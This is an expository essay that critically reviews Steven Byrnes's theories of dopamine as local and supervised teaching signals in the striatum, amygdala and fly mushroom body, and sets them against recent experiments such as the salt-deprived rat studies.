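
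The striatum needs information about context because the same act can be good in one place and bad in another, like singing in the shower and in the library. Byrnes took his main example from Fee and Goldberg's 2011 work on zebra finches. One region of the finch's brain sends signals widely across the striatum, indicating which song the bird is singing and how far along it is. Another region stores the sounds the bird can make, and has narrow connections to the striatum that loop back to where they started. The bird can therefore learn that a sound is right at one point in the song and wrong at another.

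Fee and Goldberg used this to explain why so many neurons in the striatum converge on so few in the pallidum. In rats, about 3 million converge on 30,000. In humans, more than 100 million converge on fewer than 50,000, a ratio of over 2,000 to 1. Evaluating every sound separately at every moment of a song takes many neurons, but sending back the result takes only one channel per sound.

Byrnes has since called the toy model "pretty bad". A reader pointed out that neurons in the pallidum inhibit their targets, which seems odd for something that amplifies proposals. Byrnes mainly answered that nobody should take the model literally, but he also said that inhibiting an inhibitor can have the effect of excitation. He remains more confident about context and convergence, and compares the striatum to the last hidden layer of an artificial network and the pallidum to some of the outputs that layer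 feeds.

### Rewards for the whole animal and for one circuit

Byrnes proposed that different loops receive different dopamine signals. The first class of signals carries errors in predicting overall reward. The hypothalamus and brainstem calculate this reward from pain, sweetness, hunger and probably hundreds of other inputs, as a rough measure of how well the animal is surviving and reproducing. These signals suit the parts of the brain that weigh different kinds of things against each other, such as when deciding whether to go out in the rain or stay inside.

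The second class carries errors about a local reward, which scores only one circuit's job. In Byrnes's *Star Wars* example, Han Solo fires the gun while Chewbacca flies the ship. If they share a single score, Solo may shoot badly, get a high score because Chewbacca flew well, and learn the wrong lesson. With enough practice these errors would average out, but both would learn faster with separate scores. Byrnes expected machine learning researchers to object that a single score for the final result works best in the long run. He answered that an animal, unlike a program playing Pac-Man, usually can't go on learning after it gets eaten.

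His best evidence comes from songbirds, which learn to sing by listening to themselves. In 2016 Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of singing zebra finches. Fewer than 15 percent of the dopamine neurons there project to the song system, and these were the ones that signaled errors in the song. Most of the others project to different parts of the motor system and did not respond to singing or its errors. Gadagkar's group later found that the firing of the neurons that project to the song system also follows natural variations in the song.

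This is stronger evidence than a recording or a wiring diagram alone, because it shows both what a signal contains and where it goes. It also shows that evolution can produce a local reward, though not that mammals use the same arrangement. Byrnes thought that circuits for controlling muscles might receive rewards for quick, efficient movement, and he cited evidence that dopamine accompanies large movements but not small, stereotyped ones. He had found nothing in the literature on whether those signals go specifically to the areas that control muscles.

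His proposal about visual attention is more speculative. The inferotemporal cortex recognizes objects, which should not involve a choice because there is only one right answer, so Byrnes was surprised to learn that it has complete loops through the basal ganglia. These loops pass through the tail of the striatum, where researchers had found that dopamine rises after bad events.

Byrnes suggested that the loops control what the animal looks at. If attention picks out the outline of a lion hiding in the grass, the discovery is terrible news for the animal, so the regions that plan get a dip in dopamine. But the attention circuit gets a burst, because it succeeded in finding the lion. This would explain both odd findings, but Byrnes devised it after learning of them, so they do not test it.

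### Where the prediction comes from

In 2021 Byrnes had an unusual account of where the prediction in a reward prediction error comes from. He proposed that one loop learns to predict the reward that will arrive within roughly the next second. The brain subtracts this prediction from the actual reward and sends the difference out as dopamine. The loop learns by comparing its prediction with the actual reward, so its training never involves an estimate of later rewards. Byrnes concluded that the whole system often behaves as if it were doing TD learning, although no part of the brain does it.

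The animal must still be able to judge plans whose results come later. Byrnes's example was a frightening drive to a restaurant for a delicious meal. After a few trips, the thought of going activates learned predictions of both fear and eating, and the hypothalamus and brainstem weigh one against the other.

He had two reasons for doubting TD learning. If juice arrives early, a simple TD program still predicts it at the old time and produces a negative prediction error when none comes, a mistake that animals do not make. People are also bad at adding up rewards over time. They tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

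Byrnes took much of this from PVLV, a model that Randall O'Reilly and colleagues introduced in 2007 and that Jessica Mollick and colleagues extended in 2020. PVLV also omits TD learning and uses something closer to the older Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which an animal learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it predicted.

Byrnes disagreed with Mollick's version because it has a single reward signal and lets forebrain activity determine dopamine fairly directly. He thought that the hypothalamus and brainstem must come in between, because the same bodily reaction can be a good or bad sign depending on what the body needs. As support, he pointed to the lateral habenula, a small structure whose output makes dopamine pause. Mollick and colleagues were puzzled that the amygdala does not connect to it. In Byrnes's account, the amygdala doesn't need a direct connection because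 its signals go to the hypothalamus and brainstem first.

Byrnes later described his account of the prediction as "very strange" and wrote that he could not remember why he had believed it. In 2022 he replaced it with what he calls a long-term predictor, which is close to TD learning.

A long-term predictor starts with a circuit that learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second ahead (for example, 0.3 seconds). The steering subsystem supplies that signal. When it has direct evidence, it overrides the circuit and sends the true answer. Otherwise, it sends back the circuit's latest prediction as if it were true.

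Suppose you are cold and go upstairs to get a sweater. The sweater's warmth will be direct evidence that something good has happened, but you have no such evidence during the 30 seconds on the stairs. You keep climbing because the steering subsystem accepts the prediction that things are going well.

The resemblance to TD learning is easy to see from the formulas. While the steering subsystem accepts the prediction, the error is

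value now − previous value

which is the TD formula with a reward of zero. During an override, the error is

reward now − previous value

which is the TD formula without the value of what comes next. Applied to Schultz's juice, these two formulas also give +1, +1, 0 and −1, as long as the missing juice counts as an override of zero. Those recordings therefore cannot decide between the long-term predictor and standard TD learning.

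Standard TD learning and a long-term predictor differ when several rewards are on the way. If a monkey expects two drinks of juice worth 1 each, standard TD learning, with no discount for delay, gives its situation a value of 2. A long-term predictor gives it a value of 1, because it predicts only the next override. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to the long-term predictor. He points out that when he stubs his toe, he doesn't remember 40 seconds of pain as twice as bad as 20. He allows that standard TD learning could also explain this if the reward itself depended on what the person expected.

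Byrnes also had to explain how people plan far ahead. A simple TD program passes credit back one step at a time, so at 0.3 seconds a step it would need about 10 million vacations to learn to plan one a month in advance. He answers that some thoughts last from the start of a plan until the reward. When you go upstairs to get a sweater, the idea of getting it is in your mind at the bottom of the stairs and still there when you put it on, so the brain can attach the reward to that idea in a single step.

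### Whether the account excludes anything

Byrnes has disowned the account of prediction and nearly all the neuroanatomy in the 2021 post, though he mostly stands by its arguments about function. He thinks its discussion of local rewards, a subject his later series left out, is the only part still worth reading for anyone who knows that series.

What survives is therefore mostly an argument about good design, which is hard to test with recordings. In 2022 Byrnes wrote that almost any correlation between a dopamine neuron and an animal's behavior was probably consistent with his picture. A reader objected that this was a bad sign, because a useful model should rule out some plausible firing patterns, or at least be hard to reconcile with a few known ones.

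Byrnes conceded that his discussion had "some issues". He replied that the original 1990s theory seems to imply a single dopamine signal with one clear function, whereas experimenters find dozens of signals that correlate with all kinds of things. He acknowledged that many other theories also allow for dozens of signals, and that no serious researcher still believes the original theory. He had only wanted to say how he would explain the variety.

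This reply largely concedes the objection, because variety is evidence against the 1990s theory but doesn't favor Byrnes's theory over its rivals. Byrnes has since deleted most of that discussion, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that one of the findings he cited had a different explanation.

The general idea yields a testable prediction when someone specifies which signal goes where, as in the songbird. Byrnes has published few such predictions. He says he has many opinions about dopamine and the basal ganglia that he has never written down, because he thinks they might help people build AGI without helping to make it safe. That may be a good reason not to share them, but it means outsiders cannot test them.

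### Recent experiments on dopamine

Byrnes had placed the reward for visual attention in the tail of the striatum. Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose between actions according to a sound. They found that dopamine in this region signals an "action prediction error", which The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits* describes as the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the brain predicted it.

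Suppose, for illustration, that a mouse turns left after a certain tone, and the circuit had predicted that turn with a strength of 0.2. The error is 0.8, and it makes a left turn after that tone more likely in future. Once the prediction has reached 0.9, the error is only 0.1. The calculation does not depend on whether the mouse got a reward. A mouse therefore cannot learn from this signal alone which action is best, and Greenstreet and colleagues showed with models and experiments that the signal supports reward-guided learning only when combined with ordinary reward prediction errors. Together, the two signals turn a choice that worked into a stable association. Stephenson-Jones told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, in *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, that the team thinks this mechanism is responsible for habits.

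*Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior* also casts doubt on reward prediction errors in the part of the mouse striatum that handles sound. Dopamine there rose more for ambiguous tones, which were less likely to lead to a reward, than for clear ones. The usual theory would predict a larger rise for clear tones, though the experiment did not directly test reward prediction error.

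Both results support Byrnes's general claim that different parts of the striatum receive different teaching signals. They count against his guess about the tail, because a signal that does not depend on value is not a reward for noticing something important. They do not refute that guess, since he was writing about vision and these mice were listening to sounds.

Greenstreet and colleagues also manipulated the signal and found that this affected learning, which recordings alone could not have shown. But Shizgal (2019) explains a limit of artificial stimulation. A natural error shrinks as the animal's predictions improve. An electrode that stimulates dopamine fibers directly acts after the point where the brain subtracts the prediction, so the artificial error stays the same size however well the animal predicts it. Stimulation can therefore show the effects of a dopamine burst but not what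 information a natural burst contains.

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that the cortex's predictive learning has nothing to do with dopamine. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one neutral cue predicts another, then paired the second cue with a reward, and finally tested the first cue. Before any reward was introduced, dopamine in two parts of the striatum correlated with the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues. This correlation does not show that the rats used dopamine to learn about the neutral cues, but it makes Byrnes's claim less secure.

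The last stage of the experiment fits Byrnes's account better. In one of the two regions, dopamine reflected the value of the first cue, although no reward had ever followed that cue. A simple TD program would have given it no value. In Byrnes's account, the brain can work out the value from its model of the world.

Vijay Namboodiri's group challenges the standard theory more fundamentally. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 194 Vijay Namboodiri & Ali Mohebi*, the standard account is "prospective", meaning that an animal looks ahead from a cue to the reward it expects, while Namboodiri's is "retrospective", meaning that the animal looks back from a reward to find what caused it. In the group's model, ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event may be a cause worth learning about. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes the model's memories of possible causes as fading more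 slowly when rewards are further apart.

The labels "prospective" and "retrospective" do little to distinguish the theories. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* points out that TD learning can also be described as looking backward, with an error at the time of reward correcting the values of earlier moments, and that this description is mathematically equivalent to the forward-looking one. Telling the theories apart therefore requires comparing their quantitative predictions.

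One such difference concerns how fast animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, the group reports that, across many conditions, the amount mice learned from each pairing of a cue and a reward was proportional to the time between rewards, both in their behavior and in their dopamine responses. The same was true of punishments. By this rule, 6 pairings spread over an hour teach a mouse as much as 60 in the same hour, because it learns ten times as much from each one. In most dopamine-based models, the mouse would learn more from the 60 pairings.

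Other evidence is in dispute. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and its reward by giving animals extra rewards. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they came after a different cue, and they took this as support for the prospective account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends ANCCR, replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent. Each extra reward that followed a cue would then have reinforced the animals' learning that cues in general come before rewards, which would have protected the original link.

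Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) defend a third view in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*. They argue that learning depends on how much information a cue gives the animal about when a reward will come, and they report that dopamine release reflects this too.

None of these disputes settles whether Byrnes is right, because his long-term predictor does not specify how much an animal should learn from each reward. He proposed in 2021 that another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, mainly controls the rate of learning, and in June 2026 he added that the brain sometimes sets this rate to zero, for instance when an alarm interrupts a train of thought. He could fit the mouse finding into his model by supposing that the rate also rises with the time between rewards. But his model did not predict this, so the finding would not be evidence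 for it.

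## Fly wiring and rat behavior: dopamine as a supervised signal

Byrnes also proposed that some dopamine signals indicate what a particular circuit should have done and carry no reward. He placed these signals in parts of the amygdala, in the medial prefrontal cortex (on the inner side of the frontal lobe), and in the part of the striatum that works with those two regions. In his account, these areas contain dozens to hundreds of small circuits, each with its own dopamine signal. Each circuit learns when to trigger one bodily response, such as flinching, salivating or freezing.

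### One signal for each response

*Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* explains why a brain would benefit from such signals. When a ball hits you in the face, your brainstem can easily determine that you should have flinched a moment earlier. Flinching in time is harder because it requires predicting the blow from warnings, such as a shout or a child pointing a toy gun, and the genome cannot list every warning in advance. But the late signal can train a circuit to respond to whatever came before the blow. Similarly, the taste buds connect directly to the brainstem, so when your mouth suddenly fills with salt, the brainstem can signal that you should already have been salivating.

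You can't salivate just by deciding to. Imagining a salty cracker helps a little, and fetching one helps more. Byrnes infers that the circuit for salivating and the circuits that choose actions learn from different signals. Such circuits can work against each other. Someone who enjoys being scared can watch the same horror film until the fear circuit learns that nothing in it is dangerous, and then needs a different film to feel scared again.

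If the circuits for flinching and salivating shared one teaching signal, being hit in the face by a ball would train you to salivate when the next one came. A shared signal could not specify which response was missing, so Byrnes's model needs a separate signal for each response. The genome also has to connect each signal to the right circuit over a long distance. When a reader asked how it could do this, Byrnes guessed that chemical markers guide the growing fibers.

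Byrnes's evidence from mammals is indirect. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* quotes a 2014 paper by Lammel and colleagues on a group of unusual dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. These neurons connect to the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the ventral striatum, and their electrical activity differs from that of typical dopamine neurons. Byrnes found this "very encouraging" because these are almost exactly the regions he had proposed. But the finding doesn't show what these neurons signal.

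He also cited a 1967 experiment on anesthetized cats. Stimulating different parts of the amygdala made the cats sniff, lick, swallow, salivate or turn their heads. This supports separate circuits for separate responses. Byrnes had found no particularly good evidence for or against each circuit having its own dopamine signal, so he admitted that his case was not solid.

### How a circuit could learn from the signal

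Byrnes offers a toy version of the learning rule. A circuit receives many "context" signals about what is happening in the world and the brain, plus one supervisor signal. For each context signal, it compares how often that signal is active shortly before the supervisor fires with how often it is active in general. Here is an invented example, in which the supervisor signals "you should have flinched":

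| Context signal | Active just before the supervisor fires | Active in general | Ratio | Connection to the flinch output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shout | 80% | 10% | 8 | Strong |
| Traffic noise | 50% | 50% | 1 | None |

Traffic noise comes before half of all blows, but it is just as common when no blow follows, so it doesn't help predict one. After a shout, a blow is 8 times as likely as usual, so if the chance at any given moment is 1 percent, it rises to 8 percent.

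The rule works better if the brain first combines the context signals, as the cerebellum's granule cells appear to do. A cell that responds only to a shout during a ball game, for instance, predicts a blow better than one that responds to any shout.

### The fruit fly's mushroom body

The fly evidence that Marblestone sent Byrnes concerns the mushroom body, the main center for learned associations in an insect's brain. Li, Lindsey and colleagues traced its wiring with electron microscopy in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (2020). In each half of the brain, about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells receive information, mostly about odors. Each Kenyon cell has about six inputs on average and fires only when several are active together, so each odor activates a small set of cells. The Kenyon cells' fibers run side by side through 15 compartments.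 In each compartment they meet output neurons, which influence behavior, and dopamine neurons, which change the connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons.

Li and colleagues compare this layout to the cerebellum's, as does Byrnes:

| Role in the learning rule | Fly mushroom body | Mammalian cerebellum |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Kenyon cells | Granule cells |
| Output | Output neurons | Purkinje cells |
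| Supervisor | Dopamine neurons | Climbing fibers (which don't use dopamine) |

In the fly, dopamine usually weakens the connections from whichever Kenyon cells are active, so the signal is closer to "you should not have fired" than to "you should have fired". Byrnes allowed for this, and his best example depends on it.

That example is a neuron that detects new smells, which Hattori and colleagues described in 2017. It is the output neuron of one compartment, and it responds strongly to an unfamiliar odor and triggers an alerting response. According to *A neural theory for counting memories*, each exposure weakens the connections from the Kenyon cells that the odor activates and slightly strengthens the others. If each exposure halved the strength of the active connections, the response would fall to an eighth of its original strength after three exposures. Without the slight strengthening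 of the others, the neuron would eventually stop responding to anything. Byrnes interprets the dopamine as a signal that no alarm was needed.

Byrnes called the fly evidence "crystal-clear", which is too strong for this example. According to *Postsynaptic plasticity of cholinergic synapses*, a later study of the same compartment, the odor itself activates the dopamine neurons, whether or not it turns out to be harmless. The fly may be getting used to a smell rather than learning from a later signal that the alarm was a mistake.

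The wiring also doesn't match supervisors to outputs one to one. Li and colleagues found that some compartments contain several subtypes of dopamine neuron. In one compartment, one subtype connects mainly to Kenyon cells that carry visual information and another mainly to Kenyon cells that carry odor information. This would allow more specific teaching than Byrnes described. But several dopamine neurons that signal punishment in different compartments share inputs, so they probably fire together, more like a general punishment signal.

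### Supervision or reward prediction error

Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, propose that the fly's dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, as many neuroscientists believe they do in mammals. In their model, some output neurons promote approach and others promote avoidance. The difference between the two is the fly's prediction, and

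error = (reward − punishment) − (approach − avoidance)

Suppose a sugar reward is worth 1. The error is 1 for an untrained fly and falls to 0.3 once the odor's approach signal exceeds its avoidance signal by 0.7.

Bennett and colleagues compared two versions of the model with 439 behavioral experiments, including controls, in which researchers had switched particular neurons on or off. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.68 for one version and 0.65 for the other. That is good support for a model that reduces 15 compartments to two, but Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for prediction errors in these neurons is only indirect. The one study they knew of that had measured dopamine responses throughout repeated training, by Dylla and colleagues, found that the responses shrank, as the model predicts. But the responses shrank about as much when the odor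 and the reinforcement came 90 seconds apart, and Dylla's group concluded that the neurons do not signal prediction errors. Bennett and colleagues think the evidence is insufficient either way.

Part of the disagreement is about where the brain subtracts the prediction from the outcome. *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila* (Zhao, Widmer and colleagues, 2021) describes two models. Dopamine signals the error in the first and the target that the output neuron should match in the second. If a shock has a strength of 1 and the fly predicts 0.7, dopamine is 0.3 in the first model and 1 in the second, but the output neuron can learn the same prediction from either. Byrnes said he didn't know which model was right and that it made no difference to his argument.

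His hypothesis depends more on whether the signals concern many different outputs or a single scale from good to bad. The novelty compartment is evidence for many outputs, since a smell can be new without being good or bad. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (2021) suggests that both views may be partly right. The model's dopamine neurons fell into two broad groups, one for reward and one for punishment, with subtler differences within the groups.

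Li and colleagues found extensive connections from output neurons back to dopamine neurons. In Bennett's model, such connections deliver the prediction for the brain to subtract, but Byrnes pointed out that a direct connection of this kind could also produce a novelty detector. A wiring diagram cannot settle which explanation is right, because that depends on when the neurons fire and what happens next. Li and colleagues say that not knowing which neurons fire together is probably the greatest source of uncertainty in inferring function from their map.

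Their map covered about 22,500 neurons, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* has since extended the work to a whole fly brain of about 130,000. But Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, a review of 25 years of models, still calls the mushroom body's learning rule an open question.

Even a clear answer in flies might not apply to mammals. Byrnes became somewhat more confident that the two systems share an ancestor after skimming two papers, one comparing the mushroom body to the mammalian cortex and the other, as he understood it, to the amygdala and hippocampus. But he added that a lot can change in 700 million years. He also thinks the resemblance he drew with the cerebellum almost certainly evolved independently, which is a reason for caution. If evolution produced this layout twice, finding it in a fly is weak evidence that the amygdala inherited it. The fly evidence makes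 it more plausible that dopamine can supervise a circuit, but it does not show that dopamine does so in mammals.

### The salt experiment

Byrnes's main behavioral evidence is an experiment on rats. It bears on whether mammals have trained circuits that predict bodily events, regardless of which chemical trains them. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge), which reports the experiment, was published online on 31 January 2013, although Byrnes dates it to 2014.

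The researchers trained 12 female rats. One metal lever emerged from the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the third lever. After their salt balance recovered, the rats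 were much less attracted to the salt lever.

Byrnes wrote that the rats changed almost instantly upon injection, but Robinson and Berridge did not test them until the following day. In that test, the rats instantly reacted differently to the lever. The result is still striking because if the rats had only stored a value for the lever, that value would have been strongly negative, and they would have needed to taste the salt again to revise it.

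Robinson and Berridge explain the reversal with a factor κ (kappa) that represents the state of the brain and body. Leaving out later events, the lever's attraction is roughly

learned value + log κ

In the normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value were −2 and log κ rose to 5, the attraction would be +3. The formula does not by itself explain why only the salt lever changed. Robinson and Berridge attribute that to the rats' memory of the salty taste that followed the lever.

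They also stained the brains of 21 other rats for a protein that marks recently active neurons. Rats that saw the lever while salt-deprived had more of this protein in several regions, including the ventral tegmental area. The staining shows that those regions were active, but not what their signals meant.

### Predicting salt, then judging it

Byrnes wanted to know how innate circuits could tell that the cortex was expecting salt. In *Inner alignment in salt-starved rats* he considered three answers. The cortex might have a built-in output for its prediction of every input. It might earn a reward for sending a particular signal whenever the rat tastes salt. Or, his favorite, a separate circuit might learn to recognize the expectation, in these steps:

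1. The taste of salt serves as the supervisor signal, and an assortment of neurons in the cortex provides the context.
2. The circuit learns which patterns in the cortex come before a salty taste, including the pattern for the lever.
3. When the lever appears, the circuit sends the steering subsystem a signal that means "salt expected".
4. Innate circuits combine this signal with the body's needs. If the rat is short of salt, the expectation is good news. Otherwise it is bad news.

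The trained circuit produces the same signal before and after the injection, and only the innate response to it changes. This partly solves the steering problem, because the genome has to encode a rule about salt but not about levers.

Byrnes considered other explanations. One was that the brain might be able to test how its reward system would react to an imagined taste. He thought this unrealistic because the real reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain regions, and he couldn't see how the brain would run all that on a hypothetical case. Another, which he imagined Steven Pinker would propose, was that the brain has an innate module for diet and another for navigation. Byrnes replied that an adult brain may well do such calculations, but that it has learned to do them.

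He corrected the post in 2022. He had described the rats as carrying out a plan to get salt, but the lever had never done anything, and in training the salt water arrived whatever the rat did. He now thought that when the brainstem expects something very good, it encourages whatever the cortex is thinking about. The rats happened to be looking at the lever, so they went to it and nibbled it. He also wrote that where he had said "amygdala" he should probably have named the anterior insula, a region of cortex, and its loop through the striatum. In 2024 he marked the post as deprecated.

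### Rats that did not know they wanted a drink

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), which replaced the earlier post, Byrnes describes another set of experiments that seem to contradict the salt result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. But rats that had previously had the sugar water and pellets while thirsty strongly favored the lever. Rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, whereas the salt-deprived rats did not need such experience with salt.

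Byrnes attributes this to delay. He distinguishes predictions of particular bodily events, such as tasting salt, from a general prediction of how well things are going. He proposes that the bodily predictions fade quickly when an outcome is more than a few seconds or a few steps away, while the general one extends further.

In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt water arrived as soon as it withdrew. In the thirst experiment, the rats had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser, open a flap and drink. When they were deciding whether to press, their innate circuits had no signal of an imminent drink to respond to, so the rats could rely only on the general prediction, which they had learned while hungry.

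The best evidence for this comes from the flap. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when full but rarely went on to open the flap. Near the food, their behavior matched their needs without any new experience. The smell of the food might explain this, but Byrnes reports that a more careful 1995 study confirmed that prior experience matters more for distant outcomes than for nearly immediate ones.

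Dickinson once had a similar experience. He ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, then drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls.

A 1983 experiment looks like a counterexample to Byrnes's account but fits it well. Rats that had never been short of salt pressed a lever more after experimenters deprived them of it, even though they had to walk to the salt water. Another group pressed just as much, although their lever had given plain water and the salt water had become available on its own. A specific link between the lever and salt should have made the groups differ. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage made both groups expect salt, and that they pressed the lever out of general excitement.

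Robinson and Berridge explain such contrasts differently. They note that rats newly deprived of salt have failed to work for it, which suggests that the difference is not just between salt and water. They think the crucial element is a distinctive cue that the brain can make attractive. The flap result favors an explanation based on delay over one based on a strict division between cues and actions, because opening a flap is an action. But the flap is also a cue right next to the food, so the result does not rule out their explanation.

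So far, Byrnes has mostly fitted his account to these findings rather than used it to predict them. He built the 2020 version around the salt experiment, and later conceded that people who read it naively would expect rats to succeed at tasks they in fact have to learn from experience. He already knew about the flap when he added the delay. In January 2026 he qualified the delay too. After Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, even the distant thought of eating it would probably have made him feel sick, so some bodily predictions must reach further than Byrnes had said.

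The delay makes the account easier to test. If experimenters changed only the wait and kept the drink, the need and the action the same, rats should need prior experience for the long wait and little or none for the short one. A different result would count against Byrnes's account, although he could reply that different bodily predictions fade at different rates.

Byrnes also leaves open a simpler explanation of the salt experiment. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty. They could then have learned that salt is good when they need it and applied this to the lever. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking. If this explanation is right, the experiment gives no evidence for a separate circuit that predicts salt.
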